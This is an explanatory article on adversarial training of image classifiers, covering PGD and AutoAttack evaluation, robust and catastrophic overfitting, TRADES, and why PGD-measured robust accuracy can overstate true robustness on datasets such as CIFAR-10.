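# Robust overfitting and overstated robustness in adversarial training, and the part played by low-quality data

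## What are adversarial training, PGD attacks and robust accuracy?

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. An ordinary neural network can label a photograph of a ship correctly, then label it "truck" after someone has shifted its colours by an amount no person would notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates these examples while the network is learning and trains it to label them correctly. Most rival defences had been defeated by 2020, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted adversarial training among the few that had not yet been.

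Adversarial training has two recurring problems. Resistance to attacks on new images tends to fall late in training, a problem called robust overfitting, and the usual test can overstate the network's resistance. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) traced both problems to low-quality training images, many of them ambiguous even to humans. Judging that claim requires care in interpreting the measurements.

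A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 to 255, usually divided by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to any one of these values. Most experiments in this field use ε = 8/255 (some papers round it to 0.031), which allows a change of eight colour levels up or down. A red value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, and every other value in the image may change independently by up to the same amount. If x is the image and δ the list of changes, the condition is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry in δ. The changed values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a red value of 252 can rise by only 3. An adversarial example is any x + δ within these limits that the network misclassifies, although it classified x correctly.

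### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training images. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the network f gives less probability to the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses:

minimise over θ:  Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

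The inner problem in the formula is an attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation of one image that raises the loss the most while the weights stay fixed. The outer problem is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss at these worst perturbations. In practice the two alternate. The training program attacks each image in a batch using the current weights, takes one ordinary gradient step on the attacked images, and moves on to the next batch, where it has to run new attacks because the weights have changed. These attacks typically make training more than ten times slower.

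Adversarial training takes gradient steps on the attacked images, even though the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because it shows that the gradient at the maximising perturbation gives a direction in which the maximum loss falls. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, since they aren't smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

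The objective is attractive because an inner maximum close to zero for an image guarantees that no allowed perturbation of that image fools the network. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. An attack returns a perturbation whose loss is at most the true maximum, so adversarial training in practice minimises an underestimate of the objective. How much this matters depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε, failed when ε was large. The network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and showed no robustness against multi-step attacks.

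### Two steps of a PGD attack

The multi-step attack that they used instead is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation; the attack climbs.) One step of it is

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + δₜ), y) ) ),  with limits −ε and +ε

The attack begins with δ₀ at zero or at a random point within the limits. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current altered image. The gradient contains one number for each colour value, and the sign of that number gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attack uses only the signs, moving each colour value by the step size α in that direction. It then clips any change larger than ε back to ε, which is the "projection" step. PGD-10 repeats this cycle ten times, commonly with α = 2/255.

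In an example with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the random start raises a pixel's red value from 100/255 to 105/255.

- **Step 1.** The gradient for this value, computed at the altered image, comes out at, say, +0.3. The sign is +1, so the change grows from 5/255 to 7/255. This is within the limit and there is nothing to clip. The red value is now 107/255, and the other colour values of the image have moved in the same step.
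- **Step 2.** The attack computes the gradient again, at the new image, and gets +0.002. The size is irrelevant and the sign is still +1, so the change grows to 9/255. This is past the limit, and clipping brings it back to 8/255. The red value ends at 108/255.

If the second gradient had been −0.002, the change would have gone back down to 5/255. The direction can reverse like this only because the attack takes the gradient at the perturbed image, x + δₜ. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, and Mądry and colleagues both print the update with the gradient at the clean image x. Under that formula, the gradient would be the same at every step, and each value would move in one direction until it hit the limit. Ten steps of 2/255 cover 20/255, and the whole allowed range is only 16/255 wide, so PGD-10 would end where FGSM ends. This is surely an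 error in the notation and not in the code, because Mądry and colleagues report quite different results for FGSM and a 20-step PGD on the same network, which could hardly happen if their code followed the printed formula.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It cannot exceed standard accuracy, because leaving the image alone is one of the allowed perturbations. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into the share of images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation and the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary,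 the surface where its answer changes.

Testing a model on every permitted variant of an image is impractical. An image from CIFAR-10, the standard small dataset, has 3,072 colour values. At ε = 8/255, each can take up to 17 whole-number levels, so the number of permitted variants of one image can have nearly 3,800 digits. There are more efficient ways to check than listing them all, but Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that the exact check is computationally intractable in general. Researchers instead run an attack on each test image. Robust accuracy under that attack is the percentage of images on which it fails.

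The two outcomes of an attack are not equally informative. A success settles the matter for that image, since the adversarial example is there for anyone to check. A failure means only that the handful of points the attack visited were all classified correctly; PGD-10 visits about ten. The survivors therefore include every truly robust image, plus an unknown number whose adversarial examples the attack missed. For any attack A,

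true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under A

and a stronger attack can only bring the right-hand side closer to the truth. The best-known CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows the bound coming down. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under a 7-step PGD and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD. The weights were identical throughout. None of these figures is the network's robust accuracy in the strict sense, and the last one shows only that the true value is 45.8% or less.

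Provable methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by certifying that no adversarial example lies within ε of a given image, as *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) explains. These methods require a lot of computation and do not always scale to large networks, so most of the models in this literature have only the upper bound that attacks provide.

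Mądry and colleagues gave some reason to hope that a long enough PGD attack would make the distinction unimportant in practice. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients. They acknowledged that such attacks might miss isolated, much higher maxima of the loss. Five images is also a small sample, and restarts of one method all miss whatever that method cannot find. On one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, the 2019 work on gradient-free attacks used a different measure of distance and found a bound over 22% lower than the one from a heavy PGD attack. The gap appears small elsewhere. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, plain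 PGD typically comes within 1% of an ensemble of attacks that requires much more computation. Even there, the network misclassifies some images only after thousands of steps.

The gap between accuracy under PGD and true robust accuracy can differ from one network to another, and this matters more than its average size. Suppose network A scores 52% under PGD-10 and network B scores 50%. If PGD-10 misses adversarial examples for 6% of the test images on A and for 1% on B, the true figures are 46% and 49%, and the ranking reverses. When a new training method raises accuracy under PGD, the network may have become more robust, or PGD may have become worse at attacking it, and the PGD figure alone is not enough to tell which. Papers also define robust error in different ways. Zhang and colleagues define it by the existence of an adversarial example, while Rice and colleagues define it as the error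 rate under a PGD attack.

Two practices partly guard against overestimating robust accuracy, though the measured figure is still an upper bound on the true one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, has made this routine. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack itself by running it on a version of the defence built to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real defence is little evidence of robustness.

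### TRADES

The second training method that recurs in this literature is TRADES, from Zhang and colleagues. It keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for changing the prediction:

minimise over θ:  Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ + δ)) ]

D measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The correct label y appears only in the first term. The second term penalizes differences between the network's predictions on the two images, whether or not those predictions are correct. TRADES therefore pushes the network less strongly than the min-max objective does to fit a label to which it assigns low probability. PGD solves the inner problem here too, but TRADES first adds a little random noise to the clean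 image. Without the noise, the attack would never move, because D is at its minimum of zero at the clean image and its gradient there is also zero.

The weight β (1/λ in the original notation) controls the trade-off between robust and standard accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while standard accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Dong and colleagues use β = 6.

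### Datasets, networks and checkpoints

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, ship and horse. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, so each has only 500 training images. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, also with 500 training images each, at 64×64 pixels. All three are small by current standards, and researchers use them largely because adversarial training takes so much compute.

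The usual network is the pre-activation ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and shortcut connections that carry signals past groups of layers. A Wide ResNet has more channels in each layer: WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label, although the same networks learned well from unaltered images.

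Rice and colleagues use nearly the same training recipe as Dong and colleagues, which makes their results easier to compare. Both train against PGD-10 with ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, starting with a learning rate (the size of each weight update) of 0.1 and dividing it by 10 twice. For ResNet-18, Rice and colleagues reduce the rate after 100 and 150 epochs (passes through the training set), and Dong and colleagues reduce it after 80 and 120.

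A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Papers on robust overfitting compare the best checkpoint, the one with the highest robust accuracy, with the last. Choosing the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images biases the reported accuracy upward, because the test set should play no part in building the model. Setting aside some training images as a validation set and choosing by those avoids this bias. Rice and colleagues tried both methods on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images held out for validation. The checkpoint chosen by validation had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the one chosen on the test set. Dong and colleagues report the best robust test accuracy reached during training, so their figures are probably slightly too high, by a few tenths of a point if the comparison carries over.

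## What is robust overfitting, and how large is it?

Adversarial training often produces its most robust network well before training ends. Late in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. The overfitting gap is robust test accuracy at the best checkpoint minus robust test accuracy at the last one, under the same attack.

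Their main example is a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. After 100 epochs they cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01, and shortly afterwards robust test error under PGD-10 reached its lowest point, 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, an increase of 8.2 points, or about 820 of the 10,000 test images. Over the same epochs, error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so anyone watching only that error would have thought training was going well.

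Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on three more datasets, including SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers. They also tested attacks limited by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, instead of by the largest single change.

| Dataset | Norm | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
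| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 39.0 | 45.6 ± 0.4 | 6.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 25.2 | 26.4 ± 0.3 | 1.2 | 7.2 → 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 43.2 | 51.4 ± 0.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 28.4 | 31.1 ± 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 71.9 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 6.7 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 56.8 | 62.5 ± 0.1 | 5.7 | 37.5 → 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 62.7 | 85.5 ± 8.9 | 22.8 | 37.0 → 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 ± 1.2 | 31.8 | 40.1 → 63.2 |

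The final values are averages over the last five epochs. The ± figures give the spread across those epochs, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

The ImageNet rows need more caution than the rest. Rice and colleagues continued training published robust models instead of training networks from scratch. The ℓ∞ model's robust error started at 66.4%, fell briefly to 62.7% and then rose noisily, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. Its error on unperturbed images also rose, by 13.5 points. This looks more like a general decline than like the CIFAR-10 case, where only robustness suffered. The ℓ2 radius is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 76/255, as 128/255 and as 3. It is probably 3, since the attack moves in steps of 0.5, and a single step would nearly reach 128/255 and would overshoot 76/255.

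### Why the result was a surprise

Classical statistics would predict something like robust overfitting, because a flexible model trained for too long starts to fit accidents of its training data and its predictions on new data get worse. Deep networks had become known for mostly escaping this problem. An ordinary image classifier can reach zero training error, in effect memorizing the training set, and its test error usually keeps falling or levels off. Researchers therefore normally trained for as long as possible. They did save the best checkpoint, but in ordinary training it tends to come from near the end.

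The "double descent" curve offered a theoretical explanation for this good behaviour. As networks grow, test error falls, then rises around the size at which they can just fit the training data, then falls again. If longer training also makes a model more complex in effect, it should help too. Rice and colleagues tested the two kinds of complexity separately by training Wide ResNets of many widths. Larger networks were more robust at both the best and the last checkpoint, and the double descent curve appeared, but every network still lost robustness late in training. At width factor 10, robust error rose by 8.2 points from the best checkpoint to the last. At width factor 20, the largest their hardware could run, it rose by 7.0 points, from 41.8% to 48.8%. Error can eventually fall again if training runs far past the usual 200 epochs, as the section on label noise discusses.

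### Learning rates and the usual remedies

Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 began right after the learning rate dropped, so the sudden drop was an obvious possible cause. Rice and colleagues replaced it with four gentler schedules, including one that made small cuts over 500 epochs. The error curves became smoother but still turned upward, and none of the four schedules reached as low an error as the abrupt one. Results on SVHN suggest that the low rate matters more than the drop, since training there started at 0.01 and robust overfitting began before any cut. Tuning the abrupt schedule by lowering its second rate from 0.01 to 0.006 improved the best robust error of a ResNet-18 only slightly, from 46.7% to 46.0%.

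They then went through the standard remedies for overfitting on the same ResNet-18, tuning the strength of each:

| Method | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 weight penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 weight penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Semi-supervised data | 40.2 | 47.1 |

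Weight penalties add a cost for large weights to the loss. A weak penalty left the overfitting in place. A strong one removed it, but only by holding the network back so far that its training error was as bad as its test error. (For the ℓ2 penalty, a second table in the paper has a final error of 51.4%, but the gap of 8.8 points printed beside it fits only 55.2%.)

Cutout masks a square patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. Both did better than the penalties. With mixup, robust error declined steadily through training, so it stopped the overfitting to some extent. But standard error was higher, ending at 23.3%, compared with 18.2% with early stopping.

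The semi-supervised run used 500,000 additional images that an ordinary classifier had labeled. Its gap of 6.9 points is misleading because robust error fluctuated over a range of almost ten points, even after training had converged, instead of climbing steadily. The best checkpoint came from one of the low points in that fluctuation. Semi-supervised training combined with early stopping was the only approach that clearly beat early stopping alone, and it depended on extra data, which a later section covers.

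### Early stopping and the TRADES comparison

Early stopping means monitoring robust accuracy on images outside the training set and keeping the checkpoint where it peaks. The method is decades old and requires almost no extra computation, yet it changed the ranking of published defences. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues reported 43.4% robust error for TRADES on CIFAR-10, which the field regarded as a substantial advance over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues trained the same architecture with plain PGD, kept the best checkpoint and measured 42.3% robust error under the same 20-step attack.

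TRADES benefited from early stopping. Its published code cuts the learning rate after 75 epochs and stops at epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues reproduced the experiment, the checkpoint just after that cut was the best of the run. When they ran the code to convergence with a longer schedule, robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. These two figures probably come from slightly different attacks. Under their own, slightly stronger PGD attack, the best checkpoint had an error of 45.0%, so the gap under the same attack is more likely 5.6 points than 6.5.

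Rice and colleagues may have been too sweeping when they concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared PGD training with TRADES on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, a more reliable test than PGD. At their best checkpoints, PGD training had 46.3% robust accuracy and TRADES 48.0%, although TRADES had about two points less standard accuracy. In this set-up, TRADES therefore kept a modest advantage even when both methods were stopped early. It also lost less robust accuracy by the end of training, 1.2 points against 5.0. But Rice and colleagues were surely right that comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last does not show which method is better.

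### What a validation set changes

Suppose someone measures 200 checkpoints on the test set and reports the highest accuracy. Each measurement combines the network's true accuracy with some luck on those particular images. Picking the maximum favours lucky checkpoints, and their luck will not carry over to new images, so the reported accuracy tends to be too high. With 10,000 test images and accuracy near 50%, the sampling error of one measurement is about half a percentage point. The bias from picking the maximum can be smaller than that, because all the checkpoints are tested on the same images and share much of the luck.

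In Rice and colleagues' comparison with a validation set, the bias was only 0.2 points, though the comparison covered just one network on one dataset. Measurements on their 1,000 validation images have a sampling error of about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect a fall of five to eight points. Setting those images aside removes 2% of the training data.

The way Rice and colleagues compute the gap also inflates it. They subtract the lowest single-epoch error from an average over five epochs, which would give a positive gap even if robustness fluctuated without declining. The effect is small on CIFAR-10, where the last epochs differ by less than half a point, but it is large in the semi-supervised run and probably on ImageNet.

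### Catastrophic overfitting

Robust overfitting is easy to confuse with catastrophic overfitting, a much more sudden failure. Because PGD training is slow, some researchers train against the single-step FGSM attack instead. This can work, but sometimes the network loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, followed one such collapse batch by batch at ε = 16/255. In the ninth epoch, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly 0% within 18 weight updates.

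They linked the collapse to training images for which the attack's perturbation lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these images existed before the collapse. Training on them distorted the decision boundary further, which produced more of them, and their number grew 19-fold when the collapse began. Leaving them out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

In robust overfitting, the network overfits to the training images, so it withstands PGD on those images but fails on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, it overfits to the attack used in training and fails against PGD even on the training images. Rice and colleagues point out that this gives a simple check for catastrophic overfitting, which is to run PGD on a batch of training images and see whether the network's accuracy collapses. A network with only robust overfitting passes this check.

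Robust overfitting can also occur without a collapse in training. When Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a step of 10/255, training eventually collapsed. With a step of 7/255 it didn't, but robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%, an ordinary case of robust overfitting. A shorter run of 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell, ended at 53.2% robust error, close to the best checkpoint of the long run, although training for a few epochs too many brought the overfitting back.

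Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that robust overfitting, catastrophic overfitting and overfitting in ordinary training all come from memorizing particular training patterns too strongly. Even if they share this cause, robust and catastrophic overfitting still need separate diagnoses, because a stronger training attack addresses only catastrophic overfitting.

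Catastrophic overfitting remains a problem for fast adversarial training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) traces it to the restricted directions of single-step perturbations, and reports that clipping the weights helps for a while but the overfitting may return at any point. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast configuration collapsed in about half of its runs. Adding a safeguard prevented collapse in all four runs on CIFAR-10, with 50.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

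### Does robust overfitting still occur?

Robust overfitting occurs in most recent recipes that use only the original training images. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a popular set of refinements, and robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108 and then fell. The fall was smaller at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255. AutoAttack results from Liu and colleagues show that the fall isn't caused by a weak test. With plain PGD training, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.0 points under AutoAttack and 4.4 under a 20-step PGD attack. It also fell by more than four points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Liu and colleagues' method, which averages the weights of successive epochs, reduced the CIFAR-10 drop to 0.8 points.

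These net losses understate how many images lost robustness, because other images gained it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) found that 10.2% of test images with PGD training, and 7.3% with TRADES, were robust at the best checkpoint and no longer robust at the last. The networks still largely recognized the unaltered versions of these images, but had lost the margin that protected them from an attack.

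Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, varying the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice, the ℓ∞ robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 fell from 44.1% to 37.2%. With Muon, a newer optimizer, it fell from 46.7% to 43.8%. Robust accuracy also fell for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The larger of the two tested went from 34.3% to 25.6% with SGD. On ImageNet, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained against two kinds of attack at once dropped from 22.2% to 8.4% on a sample of 2,000 images. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that how they chose the best checkpoint may introduce some bias, but such a bias could hardly account for drops this large. They recommend early stopping on robust validation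 accuracy, much as Rice and colleagues did six years earlier.

One optimizer in the comparison, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), showed practically no decline. SAM perturbs the weights during training and favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. With it, the same WRN-34-10 had 46.1% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and 46.2% at the last. The smaller transformer also held steady, though it peaked about three points lower than with SGD. SAM needs a second backward pass for every update, which makes training slower. These results suggest that robust overfitting depends on how the optimizer updates the weights as well as on the images.

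## Why can a PGD attack overstate robustness?

PGD can miss adversarial examples even when it runs for more steps. Croce and Hein traced these failures to the rule that sets the size of each step and the loss that the attack tries to increase. They replaced both, then added two older attacks to form an ensemble called AutoAttack. A network's overestimation gap is its robust accuracy under PGD-10 minus its robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

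### The fixed step size

PGD changes a colour value by the same amount α at every step. Suppose the loss is highest when one value has risen by 3/255, and the attack starts from the unchanged image with α = 2/255. Two steps take the change to 4/255, which is past the peak, so the sign of the gradient flips and the third step goes back to 2/255. The attack then alternates between 2/255 and 4/255 for as long as it runs. With a smaller α, the attack would get closer to this peak, but it would also cover less of the allowed range and might never reach a higher peak further away.

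Croce and Hein add that PGD doesn't adapt to the number of steps available, so a 1,000-step attack begins exactly like a 10-step one. It also doesn't adapt to its progress, and continues in the same way after the loss has stopped rising. They ran 1,000 steps of PGD on four adversarially trained networks, with seven step sizes between 2ε and ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at the very smallest step sizes, which did no better in the end.

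### Cross-entropy and confident networks

The other weakness is the loss. A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, z, and turns the logits into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the usual choice for PGD, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓ CE = Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ (∇ₓ zᵢ − ∇ₓ z_y)

Every term in the gradient contains the probability of a wrong class. If the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, all of these probabilities are tiny, and so is the gradient.

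Take a network with four classes whose logits for some image are (5, 3, 1, 0), where the first class is correct. Multiplying all logits by ten changes no decision on any image, because the largest logit remains the largest. The set of adversarial examples is therefore exactly the same, but the cross-entropy is very different:

| Logits | One minus the correct class's probability | Cross-entropy | DLR loss |
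|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1, 0) | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.5 |
| (50, 30, 10, 0) | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | −0.5 |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's size wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic. But single-precision numbers hold only about seven significant digits, so a probability of 1 − 0.000000002 is rounded to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower the correct class's score disappears. If the original logits are multiplied by 100 instead, the runner-up's probability is e⁻²⁰⁰, which single precision rounds to zero. The whole gradient and its sign are then zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

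Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network from a 2019 paper. The network's cross-entropy gradient was zero for nearly every colour value, and PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack work. Their improved version of PGD was also ineffective when it used cross-entropy, giving a robust accuracy of 79.7%, barely below the network's standard accuracy of 81.3%. With a different loss, the robust accuracy was 41.2%.

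This kind of failure is called gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are a poor guide for an attacker even though the network isn't robust. It can happen unintentionally, because the gradients vanish, because the network's output jumps abruptly as the image changes, or because the network contains random components and gives a different gradient each time.

The remedy that Croce and Hein propose for vanishing gradients is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

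DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and after multiplying the logits by ten it is still −(50 − 30)/(50 − 10) = −0.5. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change it either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and is positive only when the network is wrong, so raising it leads towards a misclassification. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

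The older Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss uses only the numerator. It doesn't saturate like cross-entropy, but it depends on scale, going from −2 to −20 in the example, so an extreme rescaling could still mask its gradient.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD replaces the fixed step size with an adaptive one. The user chooses only the number of iterations, and the algorithm sets the step size η based on that number and its progress.

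The algorithm starts with η = 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. To add momentum to each update, it computes an ordinary PGD step, takes 75% of it, adds 25% of the previous update, and clips the result to the allowed range. If the last update raised a value by 4/255 and the new step would raise it by 8/255, the value goes up by 7/255. If the new step would lower it by 8/255, the value goes down by 5/255.

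At fixed checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve η. The checkpoints are far apart at first and then closer together. With 100 iterations they fall after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Either of two conditions triggers a halving:

1. Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means 16 or fewer out of 22.
2. The algorithm did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

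The second condition detects cycles that the first would miss. An attack that repeats three small rises and one large fall raises the loss in 75% of its updates but makes no overall progress. After halving its step size, Auto-PGD resumes from the best point it has found. A long run therefore explores for longer before it settles. In the tests, its loss rose more slowly with a larger iteration budget but ended higher.

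### How much the step rule and the loss matter

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 networks from published defences, with 100 iterations and five restarts for each attack. The figures are mean robust accuracies, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-step PGD (momentum, step ε/4) | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

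With cross-entropy, the better step rule gained less than one point. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR gained 5.5 points, so on average the loss mattered more than the step rule. DLR and CW were close on average, but CW was 21 points weaker than DLR on one network and never more than 5 points stronger on any.

The averages probably exaggerate the benefit of DLR for ordinary adversarial training. Five of the 43 networks seem to account for most of the difference between cross-entropy and DLR, with the two losses giving results 22 to 89 points apart on those networks. On a network trained with plain PGD, the basic DLR attack was slightly weaker than cross-entropy, leaving robust accuracy at 46.0% compared with 44.8% for cross-entropy. It was slightly stronger on a TRADES network, where it left 54.0% compared with 55.3%.

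Targeting specific wrong classes helped more consistently. The targeted DLR attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, trying to raise that class's score above the correct one's. It beat the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Part of the advantage may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack used nine runs and the untargeted one used five restarts.

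### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, one run of 100 iterations.
- **Auto-PGD with targeted DLR**, 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes.
- **Targeted FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also 100 iterations for each of nine classes. It looks for the smallest change that produces an error, using a straight-line approximation of the boundary between two classes. It needs gradients of the logits but not of a loss, which makes it less sensitive to some kinds of masking.
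- **Square Attack**, a random search with up to 5,000 queries. It alters square patches of the image, keeps the changes that help, and uses no gradients at all.

The first three are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker can see inside the network and compute gradients. Square Attack is a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks. For the 49 without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all cases but one, and there it was 0.03 points higher. The published figure for that network had come from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. Thirteen of the 49 networks lost more than 10 points, and eight of them lost more than 30. The table shows seven of the CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracy in percent:

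| Training method or defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| PGD training, early stopping | 58 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 61.4 | 53.4 |
| TRADES | 56.4 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 53.1 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 |
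| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.2 | 56.6 | 35.9 | 35.4 | 61.3 | 34.2 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

Bilateral adversarial training was about 20 points more robust than plain PGD training according to its published figure, but 17 points less robust under AutoAttack.

The table also shows that in a diverse set of attacks, one can succeed where another fails completely. FAB did nothing against k-winners-take-all, a defence whose output jumps as the image changes, but Square Attack revealed its weakness. Attacks of similar strength also succeed on different images, so combining them lowers the measured accuracy further. On the bilateral network, the two best attacks left accuracy at 29.1% and 29.7%, and the ensemble left it at 26.9%. Targeted DLR was the most dependable single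 attack, never more than 12 points behind the best one in the main comparison, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was once 89 points behind.

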